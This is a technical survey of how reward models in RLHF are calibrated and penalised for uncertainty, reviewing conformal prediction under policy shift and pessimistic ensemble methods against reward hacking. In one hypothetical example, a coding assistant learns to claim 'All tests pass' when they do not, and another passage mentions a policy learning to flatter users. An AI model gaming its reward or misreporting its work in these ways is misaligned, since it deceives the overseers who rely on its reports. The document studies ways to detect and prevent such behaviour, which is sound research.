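The usual proof works here only if each run contains all the shorter ones, which can fail when the predicted ratings form two clusters. With four bins of width 0.2, 2, 0.3 and 0.3, the shortest single bin is the first, but the shortest adjacent pair is the last two. A rating in the first bin gets a score of 1, but the interval for $m = 2$ does not contain it. Pan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that ratings have a single peak, but responses that sharply divide annotators would violate this assumption.

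UARM then changes how GRPO uses the rewards. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages each response. UARM treats the interval's width $\varphi_i$ as a measure of noise in the reward $r_i$ and calculates

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{noise},i} = \frac{\varphi_i}{z_{1-\alpha/2}}, \qquad \tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise},i}} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_{\mathrm{signal}}}.$$

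Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward, and $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is a quantile of the normal distribution, 1.645 for 90% intervals. The signal variance $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{signal}}$ is the group's variance minus the average noise variance, or a tiny positive constant if that difference is negative. The first fraction is the response's weight, which approaches zero as the response's interval widens.

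The noise formula seems to contain a mistake. A 90% interval for a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, 1.645 on each side of the mean. Dividing the full width by 1.645 instead of 3.29 doubles the estimated standard deviation and quadruples the estimated noise variance. As a result, once the true noise variance reaches a quarter of the group's variance, the signal variance drops to its minimum and nearly all learning from the group stops.

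In the researchers' example of the brief tip, the concise answer scores 8 and the wordy one scores 20, in a group of four with an average reward of 9. Ordinary GRPO gives these two answers advantages of −0.15 and +1.66. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the wordy answer and 1 for each of the other three. With half-widths, the wordy answer's advantage falls to 0.40. With full widths, as published, the estimated noise exceeds the group's variance and all four advantages are close to zero.

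The corrected version still discourages the concise answer, slightly more than before, with an advantage of −0.22. The wordy answer's inflated score raised the group's average above 8, and UARM subtracts that average without any weighting. An unreliable reward therefore still affects the other responses, even when its influence on its own response is reduced.

The interval's width reflects disagreement between annotators as well as noise in the reward estimate, so UARM gives less weight to a response that annotators rate differently, even if the model predicts its average rating perfectly.

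Pan and colleagues measured the gains on the fixed test sets described earlier, scoring each method on the half of the responses it was most confident about. On HelpSteer, UARM explained 0.543 of the variance in ratings, and the best alternative explained 0.527. UARM led the best alternative by 0.024 on UltraFeedback and 0.030 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Ordinary split conformal prediction reached only 0.378 on HelpSteer, compared with 0.357 for a randomly chosen half, as expected if its intervals all have the same width. The comparison doesn't include how often any method's intervals contained the ratings.

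Neither the tables nor the coverage theorem supports the abstract's claim of less reward hacking. The tables report no policy training, and the theorem assumes that rollouts, the responses a policy writes during training, are exchangeable with the calibration data, which the researchers took from the same fixed datasets as the training data. A second theorem gives approximate conditional coverage as the calibration set grows, but it assumes independent draws from one distribution and predicted quantiles that converge to the true ones. GRPO changes the policy at every update, so later rollouts would be increasingly unlikely to resemble the calibration responses, even if the first ones did.

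## Where does conformal coverage fail when the policy changes?

Intervals calibrated on the reference policy's responses can lose coverage when optimization changes the policy. Coverage can fall slightly or almost to zero, depending on whether the optimizer favors the responses whose intervals miss. Statisticians have found several ways to restore coverage, but each requires the developer to know something about how the policy changed.

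### How far coverage can fall

The following bounds come from a short derivation, not a published study. Suppose every interval has the same width, and the intervals miss the actual rating for 10% of the reference policy's responses. In best-of-16, all 16 intervals contain their ratings with probability $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%. At least one interval misses the other 81% of the time. In the worst case, the highest-scoring response is always one of those misses, so the miss rate after selection can reach 81%.

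A developer who knows $N$ in advance can protect against this by calibrating for a lower miss rate $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy. Keeping the worst case at 10% requires

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^{16} \le 0.1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \le 1 - 0.9^{1/16} \approx 0.66\%.$$

With $n$ calibration responses, the lowest miss rate that split conformal prediction can guarantee with a finite interval is $1/(n+1)$. This calls for at least 152 responses, and with exactly 152 the interval has to be as wide as the largest residual among them. (Some prompts have higher miss rates than others, but that can't break the bound. The left-hand side is concave in $\varepsilon$, so averaging it over unequal miss rates gives at most its value at the average rate.)

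The extra width depends on the tails of the error distribution. The half-width grows from 1.64 to 2.72 if the errors follow a standard normal distribution, and from 2.35 to 6.8 if they follow a $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Reinforcement learning has no such cap on the likelihood ratio. If 10% of intervals miss under the reference policy, a new policy could write only the responses whose intervals miss, in the same proportions as before. Each of those responses would become ten times as likely, so every interval would miss at a KL divergence from the reference policy of $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.3 nats. In the worst case, a divergence of 0.04 nats is enough to double the miss rate to 20%, and 0.51 nats is enough to raise it to 50%.

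Lowering the base miss rate hardly helps when only the KL divergence is limited. To keep the miss rate at 10% for every policy within a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the base policy, the base miss rate would have to be about four in a trillion, and nobody could collect enough labels to calibrate to that rate. A limit on KL divergence is therefore much weaker protection than a limit on the likelihood ratio.

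### What decides how near practice comes to the worst case

The worst case requires every response whose rating falls outside its interval to have a higher proxy reward than every other response. If misses were independent of the proxy reward, the miss rate would stay at 10% for any $N$. The actual miss rate depends on how often the intervals miss among responses with high proxy rewards, because best-of-N selects from those.

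Suppose the true reward and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and the ratings equal the true reward. Half the misses are then underestimates, which selection for high scores tends to avoid. The miss rate still rises with $N$, but more slowly than in the worst case:

| $N$ | Miss rate, normal errors | Worst-case miss rate | Base rate that keeps the worst case at 10% | Calibration responses needed |
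|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 4 | 15% | 34% | 2.6% | 38 |
| 16 | 31% | 81% | 0.66% | 152 |
| 64 | 50% | 99.9% | 0.16% | 607 |
| 1,000 | 81% | 100% | 0.011% | 9,491 |

The 31% miss rate for best-of-16 depends on how much the responses differ in quality. If true reward varies three times as much as the error, the miss rate is 14%, because most selected responses are better than the rest. If all the responses are equally good, best-of-16 selects the one whose reward is most overestimated, and the miss rate is 56%.

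Scoring responses pessimistically, by a lower bound, makes the problem worse. The interval then needs only a lower end, so every miss is an overestimate. If the true rewards and the reward model's errors have equal spreads, a 90% lower bound exceeds the true reward for 48% of responses selected as the best of 16.

Changing the policy can lower or raise conformal coverage. In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022) studied policies that are given a context, choose an action and receive an outcome, which correspond to a prompt, a response and a reward. In a simulation with a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90% of outcomes under the original policy and 85% under the policy that differed most from it. On website recommendation data, coverage rose from 91% to 96%.

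That rise gives little reassurance about reward models, because the policy was moving away from the top-scoring option, whereas optimization moves a policy toward it. Half of the time, the original policy recommended the website that a classifier rated most relevant. The policy that differed most from it did so only 10% of the time.

### Reweighting the calibration responses

If a developer knows how much more likely each response has become, the calibration set can stand in for the new policy's responses. This is the idea of weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Let $w_i$ be the likelihood ratio $\pi(y_i|x_i)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i|x_i)$ for calibration response $i$, and $w$ the ratio for the new response. The method gives them the shares

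$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^n w_j + w}, \qquad p_{n+1} = \frac{w}{\sum_{j=1}^n w_j + w}.$$

The half-width of the interval is then the smallest residual $q$ for which the calibration responses with residuals up to $q$ have a total share of at least $1-\alpha$. The new response's residual is unknown and could be the largest, so the method places its share $p_{n+1}$ at infinity. If all the ratios are 1, each share is $1/(n+1)$ and the method reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction.

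Suppose 90 of 99 calibration responses are prose and nine are lists, and every list has a larger residual than any prose answer. Ordinary 90% calibration sets the interval's half-width to the 90th smallest residual, which is the largest among the prose answers. If the new policy writes lists half of the time, the interval will miss nearly all of the lists and so nearly half of all responses. Weighted calibration corrects for the change by weighting each response by its likelihood ratio, which is 5.5 for a list and 0.55 for prose. When the new response is a list, the 90 prose answers together have 47% of the total weight, and each calibration list has 5.3%. All nine lists are needed to reach 90%, so the half-width becomes the largest residual among the lists.

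Tibshirani and colleagues proved that these intervals have at least $1-\alpha$ coverage if the ratios are exact and the distribution of ratings for a given input has not changed. The ratios can all be off by the same constant factor, because it cancels in the shares.

They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from airfoils, over 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary intervals with a 90% target had 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting by the true ratios restored coverage to 90.8%, though it varied more from split to split. The cause of the variation was a loss of usable data, which statisticians measure by the effective sample size,

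$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

When the researchers ran ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data with only $\hat n$ calibration points, the coverage varied by about the same amount.

A more serious problem arises when the new response's share of the total weight, $p_{n+1}$, exceeds $\alpha$. The calibration responses then have less than $1-\alpha$ of it, so no finite interval is wide enough. If 999 calibration responses have an average weight of 1 and the new response has a weight of 148, its share is $148/1{,}147$, or 12.9%, and a 90% interval has to be infinite. In this example, the interval is infinite whenever the new response's weight is above 111.

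A weight of 148 is typical for a policy 5 nats from the reference policy, because the KL divergence is the average log weight of the new policy's responses and $e^5 \approx 148$. An infinite interval is still valid, and it correctly indicates that the calibration data contain too little information about such responses. But it gives no limit on how far the reward model may have overrated one.

### Why the weights of long texts vary so much

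A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the likelihood ratio is also a product. Suppose training changes each token's log-probability by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. If these changes are independent, their sum over 500 tokens has a standard deviation of 2.2. A response one standard deviation above average then has 87 times the weight of a response one standard deviation below.

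If the log weights follow a normal distribution with variance $s^2$ under the reference policy, their mean must be $-s^2/2$ for the weights to average 1. The KL divergence is then $s^2/2$, and the effective sample size is roughly $n e^{-s^2}$. With 999 calibration responses, that is about 135 at 1 nat and 7 at 2.5 nats, the divergence in the example with 500 tokens. At 5 nats it is less than one. About half of the expected total weight then belongs to responses that together make up less than 1 in 1,000 draws from the reference policy, so a calibration set of 999 may contain none of them.

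Most of this variation may be unrelated to reward. If the reference policy opens 1% of its responses with "Certainly" and the new policy opens 60% with it, those responses get a weight of about 60, whether or not that word affects the reward model's errors. About ten of the 999 calibration responses would then make up 60% of the total weight.

Tibshirani and colleagues describe how to avoid this problem when the whole shift acts through a simpler variable. If people's ancestry affects their genes, and two populations differ only in their mix of ancestries, the likelihood ratio for the genes reduces to the ratio for ancestry. In best-of-N sampling, a response's rank among responses to its prompt plays the role of ancestry. Selection depends only on this rank, so the weight is $Nu^{N-1}$, where $u$ is the rank as a fraction from 0 to 1. A developer can estimate $u$ by drawing more responses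 to the same prompt. For best-of-16, no weight exceeds 16, and 999 calibration responses have an effective sample size of about 121. With the same number of calibration responses, intervals can become infinite once $N$ passes roughly 111.

Weighting by proxy reward alone is less safe in reinforcement learning. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective also weights a prompt's responses this way, but PPO may depart from that solution if the policy learns a new way to earn a high score. The weights would then hide the most important change, which is that responses with that score no longer resemble the reference policy's responses with the same score.

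Developers can often calculate the full ratio exactly, since they have both models. But if the calibration responses came from people or from a model whose probabilities are unavailable, the denominator is unknown. And if the reference policy sampled only from its most likely tokens, as many systems do, some of the new policy's responses had zero probability under it, so they have no finite ratio.

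If the ratio is unknown, the developer can estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and using its predicted odds as weights. In the airfoil test, which had five input variables, this gave 91.0% coverage with either of two classifiers. One of them, a random forest, sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to an input being new, which implied an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. A classifier could probably separate a heavily optimized policy's responses from the reference policy's almost perfectly. Limiting the probabilities would then make the intervals finite by understating the weights.

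Taufiq and colleagues avoid weighting by the response. Their intervals are for the outcome a new policy would get in a given context, and the weight is the ratio of that outcome's probability under the two policies. For a language model this would replace the ratio of two long texts' probabilities with the ratio of two probabilities for a rating. They also proved that if the estimated weights $\hat w$ average 1 and differ from the true ones, coverage falls below its target by at most

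$$\Delta_w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lvert \hat w - w \rvert,$$

where the average is over the original policy's data.

To calculate these weights, however, a developer needs to know how the rating depends on the response, which is what the reward model was supposed to predict. If the reward model overrates an exploit, weights based on its predictions will underestimate how often the new policy gets low ratings. Taufiq and colleagues estimated this relation with neural networks in simulations, and coverage stayed between 89% and 91%. But the simulated policies had only four or five actions to choose from, and every action was common under the original policy.

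### When the calibration data helped to shape the policy

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the new policy doesn't depend on the calibration labels. This assumption fails if the developer calibrates on the reward model's training data. Suppose an annotator mistakenly gives a wordy answer a 5 instead of a 2. The reward model may fit the mistake, so the residual for this answer is small, and the policy then learns to write more answers like it.

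*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. The labeled data determine which inputs come next, but the distribution of labels for any given input stays fixed. The paper's solution changes the numerator of each weight. For data point $i$, the numerator is the probability of $y_i$ under the policy that would have resulted if the new response, with a candidate rating $r$, had replaced that point in the data. The denominator is the reference policy's probability of $y_i$. The interval contains each candidate rating that looks plausible under the weights computed with it.

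The developer therefore needs to know what the whole training process would have produced from slightly different data. With 999 data points and 100 candidate ratings, the direct method takes about 100,000 training runs. Fannjiang and colleagues reduce that to one run per data point for simple models such as ridge regression, but even 1,000 runs of reward modeling and reinforcement learning would be impractical.

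A much easier solution is to hold out the calibration data. If training never used those labels, they are independent of the policy, and the problem becomes ordinary covariate shift with ordinary weights. This holds however many updates the policy has had, since the ratio uses the final policy's probabilities, not those of intermediate policies. But a developer who uses the calibration labels to pick a checkpoint or a KL penalty makes the policy depend on them again.

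Fannjiang and colleagues tested their methods on protein design, where a regression model predicts how well a protein will work and an algorithm proposes proteins with high predictions. In one set of experiments, they drew proteins with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the prediction. This distribution is the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective with a uniform reference policy and $\tau = 1/\lambda$. They used 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all with known brightness, so they could check every interval. In 2,000 trials per setting, coverage of the blue fluorescence was close to the 90% target and never above 92.4%. But with strong optimization and little training data, many intervals contained the entire range of brightness.

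For viral shell proteins, the researchers had millions of labels and could hold out 10,000 for calibration. Coverage was again very close to 90%. Almost none of the intervals were infinite up to $\lambda = 4$, but at $\lambda = 7$ more than 17% were. These sequences varied at only 21 positions, with four options at each. Intervals for responses with hundreds of tokens, each from a vocabulary of many thousands, would probably become infinite much sooner.

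Many projects collect new labels from the optimized policy, retrain the reward model and optimize again, so each round's responses depend on all the earlier labels. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to this case. It proves that suitable weights exist for any joint distribution of the data that has a density. Each point's weight is the probability that it arrived last, given all the values but not their order. In general, calculating this requires the full joint density and a sum over every possible order. For 20 calibration points and one test point, there are about $5 \times 10^{19}$ orders.

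The sum is simpler if labels for a given input have a fixed distribution and the developer knows the probability with which each round selected its inputs. After many rounds, it is still too long to compute. With 100 initial points and ten rounds that each add one point, it takes around $10^{20}$ operations. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the terms for the last few rounds. Keeping two rounds takes about 12,000 operations, but the shortened sum is an approximation, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

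In simulations of protein design with a neural network, conformal prediction with weights based on the last three or four rounds kept coverage at the target through all ten rounds. Ordinary conformal prediction and the single-round method both fell below the target. The multi-round intervals were occasionally infinite, but limiting how strongly each round could favor particular proteins made them finite without losing coverage.

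### Bounds based on distance

A developer who can't calculate the weights can still bound the loss of coverage with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A missed rating is an event, so with held-out calibration data the miss rate can't rise by more than this distance. Prinster and colleagues describe a more general bound by Barber and colleagues (2023) on the worst-case loss of coverage when the developer fixes the weights in advance instead of deriving them from the shift.

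The distance between two policies is easier to estimate than the weighted intervals because it is the average of $\max(0, 1-w)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, over the reference policy's responses. But the distance grows quickly. For best-of-2 it is 0.25, so 90% intervals keep at least 65% coverage. For best-of-16 it is 0.78, which guarantees only 12% coverage, and from best-of-47 onward the bound guarantees nothing. The direct calculation for best-of-N is tighter and guarantees 81% for best-of-2 and 19% for best-of-16. If the log weights are normally distributed, the distance bound is already down to 72% for a reinforcement learning policy only 0.1 nats from the reference policy.

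*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) compares a bound of this type with measured coverage. Its method decides how many answers GRPO should sample for each training problem. An exact checker provides the rewards, and the method doesn't calibrate a reward model. For mathematics and science problems, it ranks the sampled answers by frequency and keeps enough of the most frequent ones for the set to contain the correct answer with a chosen probability. Sampling stops when the set has shrunk to a single answer. The calibration data are problems with known solutions.

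To test the effect of a shift, the researchers trained and calibrated a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a target of 88%, then measured coverage on other benchmarks:

| Test problems | Estimated distance | Lower bound | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

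The miss rate rose from 12% to 30%, which seems a poor result for a method chosen for its guarantee. Fayyazi and colleagues still conclude that the thresholds are robust, because coverage stayed above the bound. The policy was also the same in every row of the table, so the table shows the effect of changing the problems, whereas optimizing against a reward model changes the responses.

The bounds are also doubtful. The researchers estimated the distance from the share of problems solved, the variance in response length and the overlap in vocabulary with the calibration problems. Two distributions can look similar in a few summary features and still be far apart, so an estimate of this kind can be too low but, apart from sampling error, not too high. Almost anyone could tell a grade-school word problem from a graduate-level science question, which puts the true distance between those benchmarks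 close to 1. A valid bound based on the full distance would then guarantee nothing for GPQA-Diamond. (The paper elsewhere gives 83.8% coverage on GSM8K against a target of 84%, apparently for the same model at the same training step, and doesn't explain the difference.)

### Covering a chosen class of shifts

A developer can ask for coverage under many possible policies at once, instead of calculating the weights for one known policy. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) does this by letting the width of the interval depend on features of the input. The developer chooses $d$ features $\Phi(x,y)$, such as the response's length or whether it contains a list. The method fits a quantile regression of the residuals on those features, including the new response in the fit with each candidate rating in turn. For independent calibration data, coverage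 is at least $1-\alpha$ under every policy whose likelihood ratio is a non-negative linear combination of the features.

If the features are indicators for groups of responses, each group gets its own coverage guarantee, even when the groups overlap. Coverage then still holds for a policy that writes more lists, long answers or long lists, provided that the responses within each group stay the same. The developer doesn't need to know how much more often the policy writes them.

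Best-of-N fits this framework well because its likelihood ratio is $Nu^{N-1}$. With the seven features $1, u, u^3, u^7, u^{15}, u^{31}$ and $u^{63}$, a developer could calibrate once and get valid intervals for best-of-1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and for any mixture of them. The developer would have to rank the calibration responses accurately near the top, where $u^{63}$ changes fast, and the intervals there could be very wide.

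In reinforcement learning, choosing the features means predicting what optimization will change. A class of shifts built from length and formatting gives no guarantee for a policy that learns to flatter its users. Adding features makes the class larger, but each one requires more calibration data. Once there are more features than calibration responses, the regression can fit any set of residuals exactly, and the interval contains every possible rating. Gibbs and colleagues can handle much richer classes by penalizing complicated fits, but coverage for a given shift may then fall below the target. Their method can estimate the shortfall if the developer specifies the shift.

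### When the same response earns a different reward

All of these methods assume that a given response has the same distribution of true rewards before and after the policy changes. Suppose readers rate a confident tone highly at first, and the calibrated interval for a confident answer runs from 3 to 5. After a few months they tire of the tone and rate most confident answers 2. If the policy hasn't changed since calibration, every likelihood ratio is 1, so weighting leaves the interval at 3 to 5.

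A change in the policy can also reduce coverage if the recorded response omits something that affects the reward. Suppose a coding assistant ends its work with the message "All tests pass", and the reward model receives only that message. Under the reference policy the claim is true 95% of the time, so an interval that contains only high rewards has 95% coverage. After optimization, the policy writes the message whether or not the tests pass, and the claim is true 40% of the time. Because the text is identical in both cases, giving the old messages more weight doesn't help. They are still true 95% of the time, so the interval stays high and coverage falls to 40%.

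In this example, the developer could fix the problem by adding the test results to the reward model's input. True and false claims would then be different inputs with different likelihood ratios, and the change would again be ordinary covariate shift. The developer has no similar fix when the missing information is a change in what readers want.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* also covers label shift, where the mix of labels changes but the distribution of inputs with each label stays the same. The weights are then ratios of label frequencies. A policy would fit this assumption if it wrote bad responses more or less often without changing what they look like. The assumption fails once the policy finds a new exploit. A developer can't check whether it still holds from the new responses and their proxy rewards alone, and needs new ratings.

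## Do penalties for uncertainty prevent overoptimization?

An error estimate affects a policy only if a developer builds it into the objective. The usual method, pessimism, replaces the reward model's best estimate with a low plausible value. Responses with uncertain rewards then score lower, so the policy should exploit fewer of the reward model's errors. Researchers have tested this against gold rewards since 2023. Pessimism removed overoptimization completely in some experiments, but in others the policy did worse than it would have without the penalty.

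### How a penalty changes the choice of response

Suppose a reward model or an ensemble gives each response an estimated reward $\hat r$ and a standard deviation $u$. Three pessimistic scores are common:

$$\hat r - k u, \qquad \min_j r_j, \qquad \hat r - \lambda u^2.$$

The rewards penalized for uncertainty are a lower confidence bound, the lowest score in an ensemble, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The caution penalty on unfamiliar responses was similar but used a novelty score instead of the uncertainty.

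If a developer doubles all the scores, the standard deviation doubles but the variance quadruples, so the coefficient $\lambda$ on a variance penalty has to be retuned for every reward scale. Using the ensemble's lowest score requires no coefficient, but that score falls as the ensemble grows. If members' scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

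The case for pessimism rests on a short argument. Assume that the true reward $r$ of every candidate response is within $u$ of its estimate. Let $\hat y$ be the response with the highest lower bound and $y^*$ the response that is really best. Then

$$r(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat y) - u(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(y^*) - u(y^*) \;\ge\; r(y^*) - 2u(y^*).$$

The chosen response is worse than the best one by at most twice the best one's error bar. Large errors on other responses do no harm, because their error bars are large too. Without the penalty, the loss can be as large as $u(\hat y) + u(y^*)$, and optimization tends to find responses for which $u(\hat y)$ is large.

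The pessimistic rule can reject good but unusual responses. If the best response has a true and estimated reward of 5 and an error bar of 1.5, its lower bound is 3.5. An ordinary response with a reward of 4 and an error bar of 0.2 has a lower bound of 3.8, so the rule selects it, and the reward is one point lower than it could have been. The argument also fails if even one exploit has an error bar that is too small.

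### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance rule

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these ensemble rules from a single formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with distribution $p$, such as the scores of an ensemble's members with equal weights. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with any distribution $Q$ to make the reward look bad, but has to pay $b$ for each nat of KL divergence from $p$. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

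$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) \big\}.$$

To solve this, let $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/b}]$ and let $Q^*$ be the distribution proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/b}$. Substituting $Q^*$ into the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - b\log Z.$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $Q = Q^*$. Therefore

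$$\tilde r = -b \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big].$$

When $b$ is very large, the adversary changes almost nothing and the formula returns a value close to the mean. As $b$ approaches zero, it returns the lowest score. In between, it expands as $\bar r - u^2/2b$ plus terms for skewness and higher moments. For a normal distribution those terms are zero, so the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/2b$ is exact.

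Suppose five reward models give a response the scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1. Their mean is 3 and their variance is 5.

| $b$ | Mean | Exact formula | Variance rule | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2.78 | 2.75 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.20 | −2 | −1 |

At $b = 1$, the adversary puts 97% of the weight on the one low score. At $b = 0.5$, the variance rule gives −2, which is below every member's score, so no weighted average of those scores can equal it.

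The close match at $b = 1$ is partly luck, because it depends on dividing the sum of squared deviations by four, one less than the number of members. Dividing by five instead gives a variance of 4, and the rule returns 1 at $b = 1$ and −1 at $b = 0.5$. Adding the skewness term then moves the result at $b = 1$ from 1 to −1, further from the exact value. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate higher moments. Even the variance has a relative error of about 71% with five members.

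The paper also suggests setting $b$ equal to $\tau$, the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy, so that developers needn't tune $\lambda$. It is hard to see why the two should be equal, and the paper notes they serve different purposes. With $\tau = 0.01$, the suggested $\lambda$ is 50, whereas successful experiments with that KL coefficient used a $\lambda$ of about 0.1. The paper reports no experiments of its own.

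If a developer averages over the uncertainty in the Bayesian way that Hahami and colleagues describe, instead of assuming an adversary, the reward becomes the more optimistic $b \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/b}]$. For the five scores above at $b = 1$, this is 3.78, which is higher than the mean. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify a lower score. Justifying one also requires the belief that optimization will push the policy toward outputs whose rewards are overestimated.

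### Ensemble penalties in 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* was the first systematic test of these rules on language models. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. Most experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward and labeled the training pairs. In half the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

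The best-of-N experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Selecting by the ensemble's mean, its minimum or the variance rule raised the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean still led to overoptimization, but the gold reward did not decline under the minimum or the variance rule. Since the mean also improved greatly on a single model, much of the gain came from averaging, and the pessimism of the other two rules mainly prevented the later decline.

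In PPO without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) stopped it with no noticeable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model and noisy labels, stopping it required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

Ensembles with four members did nearly as well as those with five and clearly better than those with three, and most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked. The benefit also remained when Coste and colleagues used a reward model about as large as the policy.

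The researchers also tracked the variance among the members' scores during PPO. With noisy labels, it rose about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Because the penalty rewards the policy for keeping this variance low, low variance is no longer independent evidence that the scores are right.

This setup suits ensembles. The gold model supplied the labels, as in Yang and colleagues' best-of-N test, so the ensemble members had no annotator bias to share, and reversing labels at random doesn't add one. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles were trained on human preferences and kept rewarding habits that their members all scored highly. In best-of-64, averaging the members' scores worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them.

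### Training against the worst plausible reward model

Penalizing each response separately means giving every response a worst-case score, even though no single plausible reward model may score all of them that low. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) proposed a less pessimistic method called AdvPO. It searches for the one plausible reward model that gives the whole policy the lowest score, then trains the policy against that model.

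AdvPO considers uncertainty only in the last layer, where the reward is $\theta^\top f$. The plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the trained weights $\hat\theta$:

$$(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top S\,(\theta - \hat\theta) \le B^2.$$

The matrix $S$ adds up the features in the training data, so the ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the data cover well. AdvPO also compares the policy with a set of acceptable responses, such as human-written answers. Let $g$ be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the comparison responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy's smallest plausible advantage over them is

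$$\hat\theta^\top g - B\sqrt{g^\top S^{-1} g}.$$

The square root applies to the average change in features, and this makes the method less pessimistic. Suppose humor has a standard deviation of 0.71 per unit, as in the earlier two-feature example, and $B = 1$. If half of the policy's responses become one unit funnier and half one unit less funny, a penalty on each response averages 0.71. In AdvPO the changes cancel and the penalty is zero. If every response becomes one unit funnier, both methods subtract 0.71. (The cancellation can also hide a problem, if the policy adds overrated jokes on some prompts and removes good ones on others.)

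Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO on summaries and assistant dialogues, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy and policy. With ordinary PPO, gold reward rose and then fell on both tasks. With AdvPO, gold reward stayed high and the policy stayed much closer to its starting point. The last-layer uncertainty grew as the proxy and gold rewards diverged, but the spread between the scores of three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not reliably do so on summaries.

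The next experiment used reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4, together with human labelers, compared the resulting policies. AdvPO beat PPO on 75% of summaries and lost on 18%. On dialogues it won 31%, lost 20% and tied on the rest.

Much of the advantage on summaries may have come from the comparison responses. AdvPO's lead shrank to 16 points against a version of PPO that used the same responses but no uncertainty estimates. AdvPO without those responses lost to the full method on 74% of summaries. On dialogues, AdvPO's lead over PPO was about the same with or without them. Training with a penalty on each response, based on the same uncertainty estimate, beat ordinary PPO by 20 points on summaries and 6.5 on dialogues.

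The theory supports the ellipsoid less strongly than these results do. Zhang and colleagues prove that it bounds the reward model's error, but their proof covers only infinitely wide networks, and the bound includes an additional constant. They drop this constant, so an exploit whose error lies within it gets no penalty.

### A comparison from 2026

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compares several penalties under the same conditions and introduces a new one, SignCert-PO. It starts from a version of GRPO that doesn't divide the advantage $A_j$ by the group's standard deviation. The sign of $A_j$ decides whether training makes a response more or less likely, so getting the sign wrong is the worst mistake.

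SignCert-PO measures how far the last layer's weights would have to move to reverse the sign. If $f_j$ is the response's feature vector and $\bar f$ is the group's average, the distance is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert f_j - \bar f \rVert}.$$

The method then multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 2, their features are 1 and 5 units from the average, and $\epsilon = 0.5$. Their distances $\Delta_j$ are 2 and 0.4, so their advantages become 1.5 and −0.5, and training now discourages the second response. This reversal can be common, because the researchers choose $\epsilon$ so that a fixed share of the advantages in each batch change sign, 40% in one set of runs.

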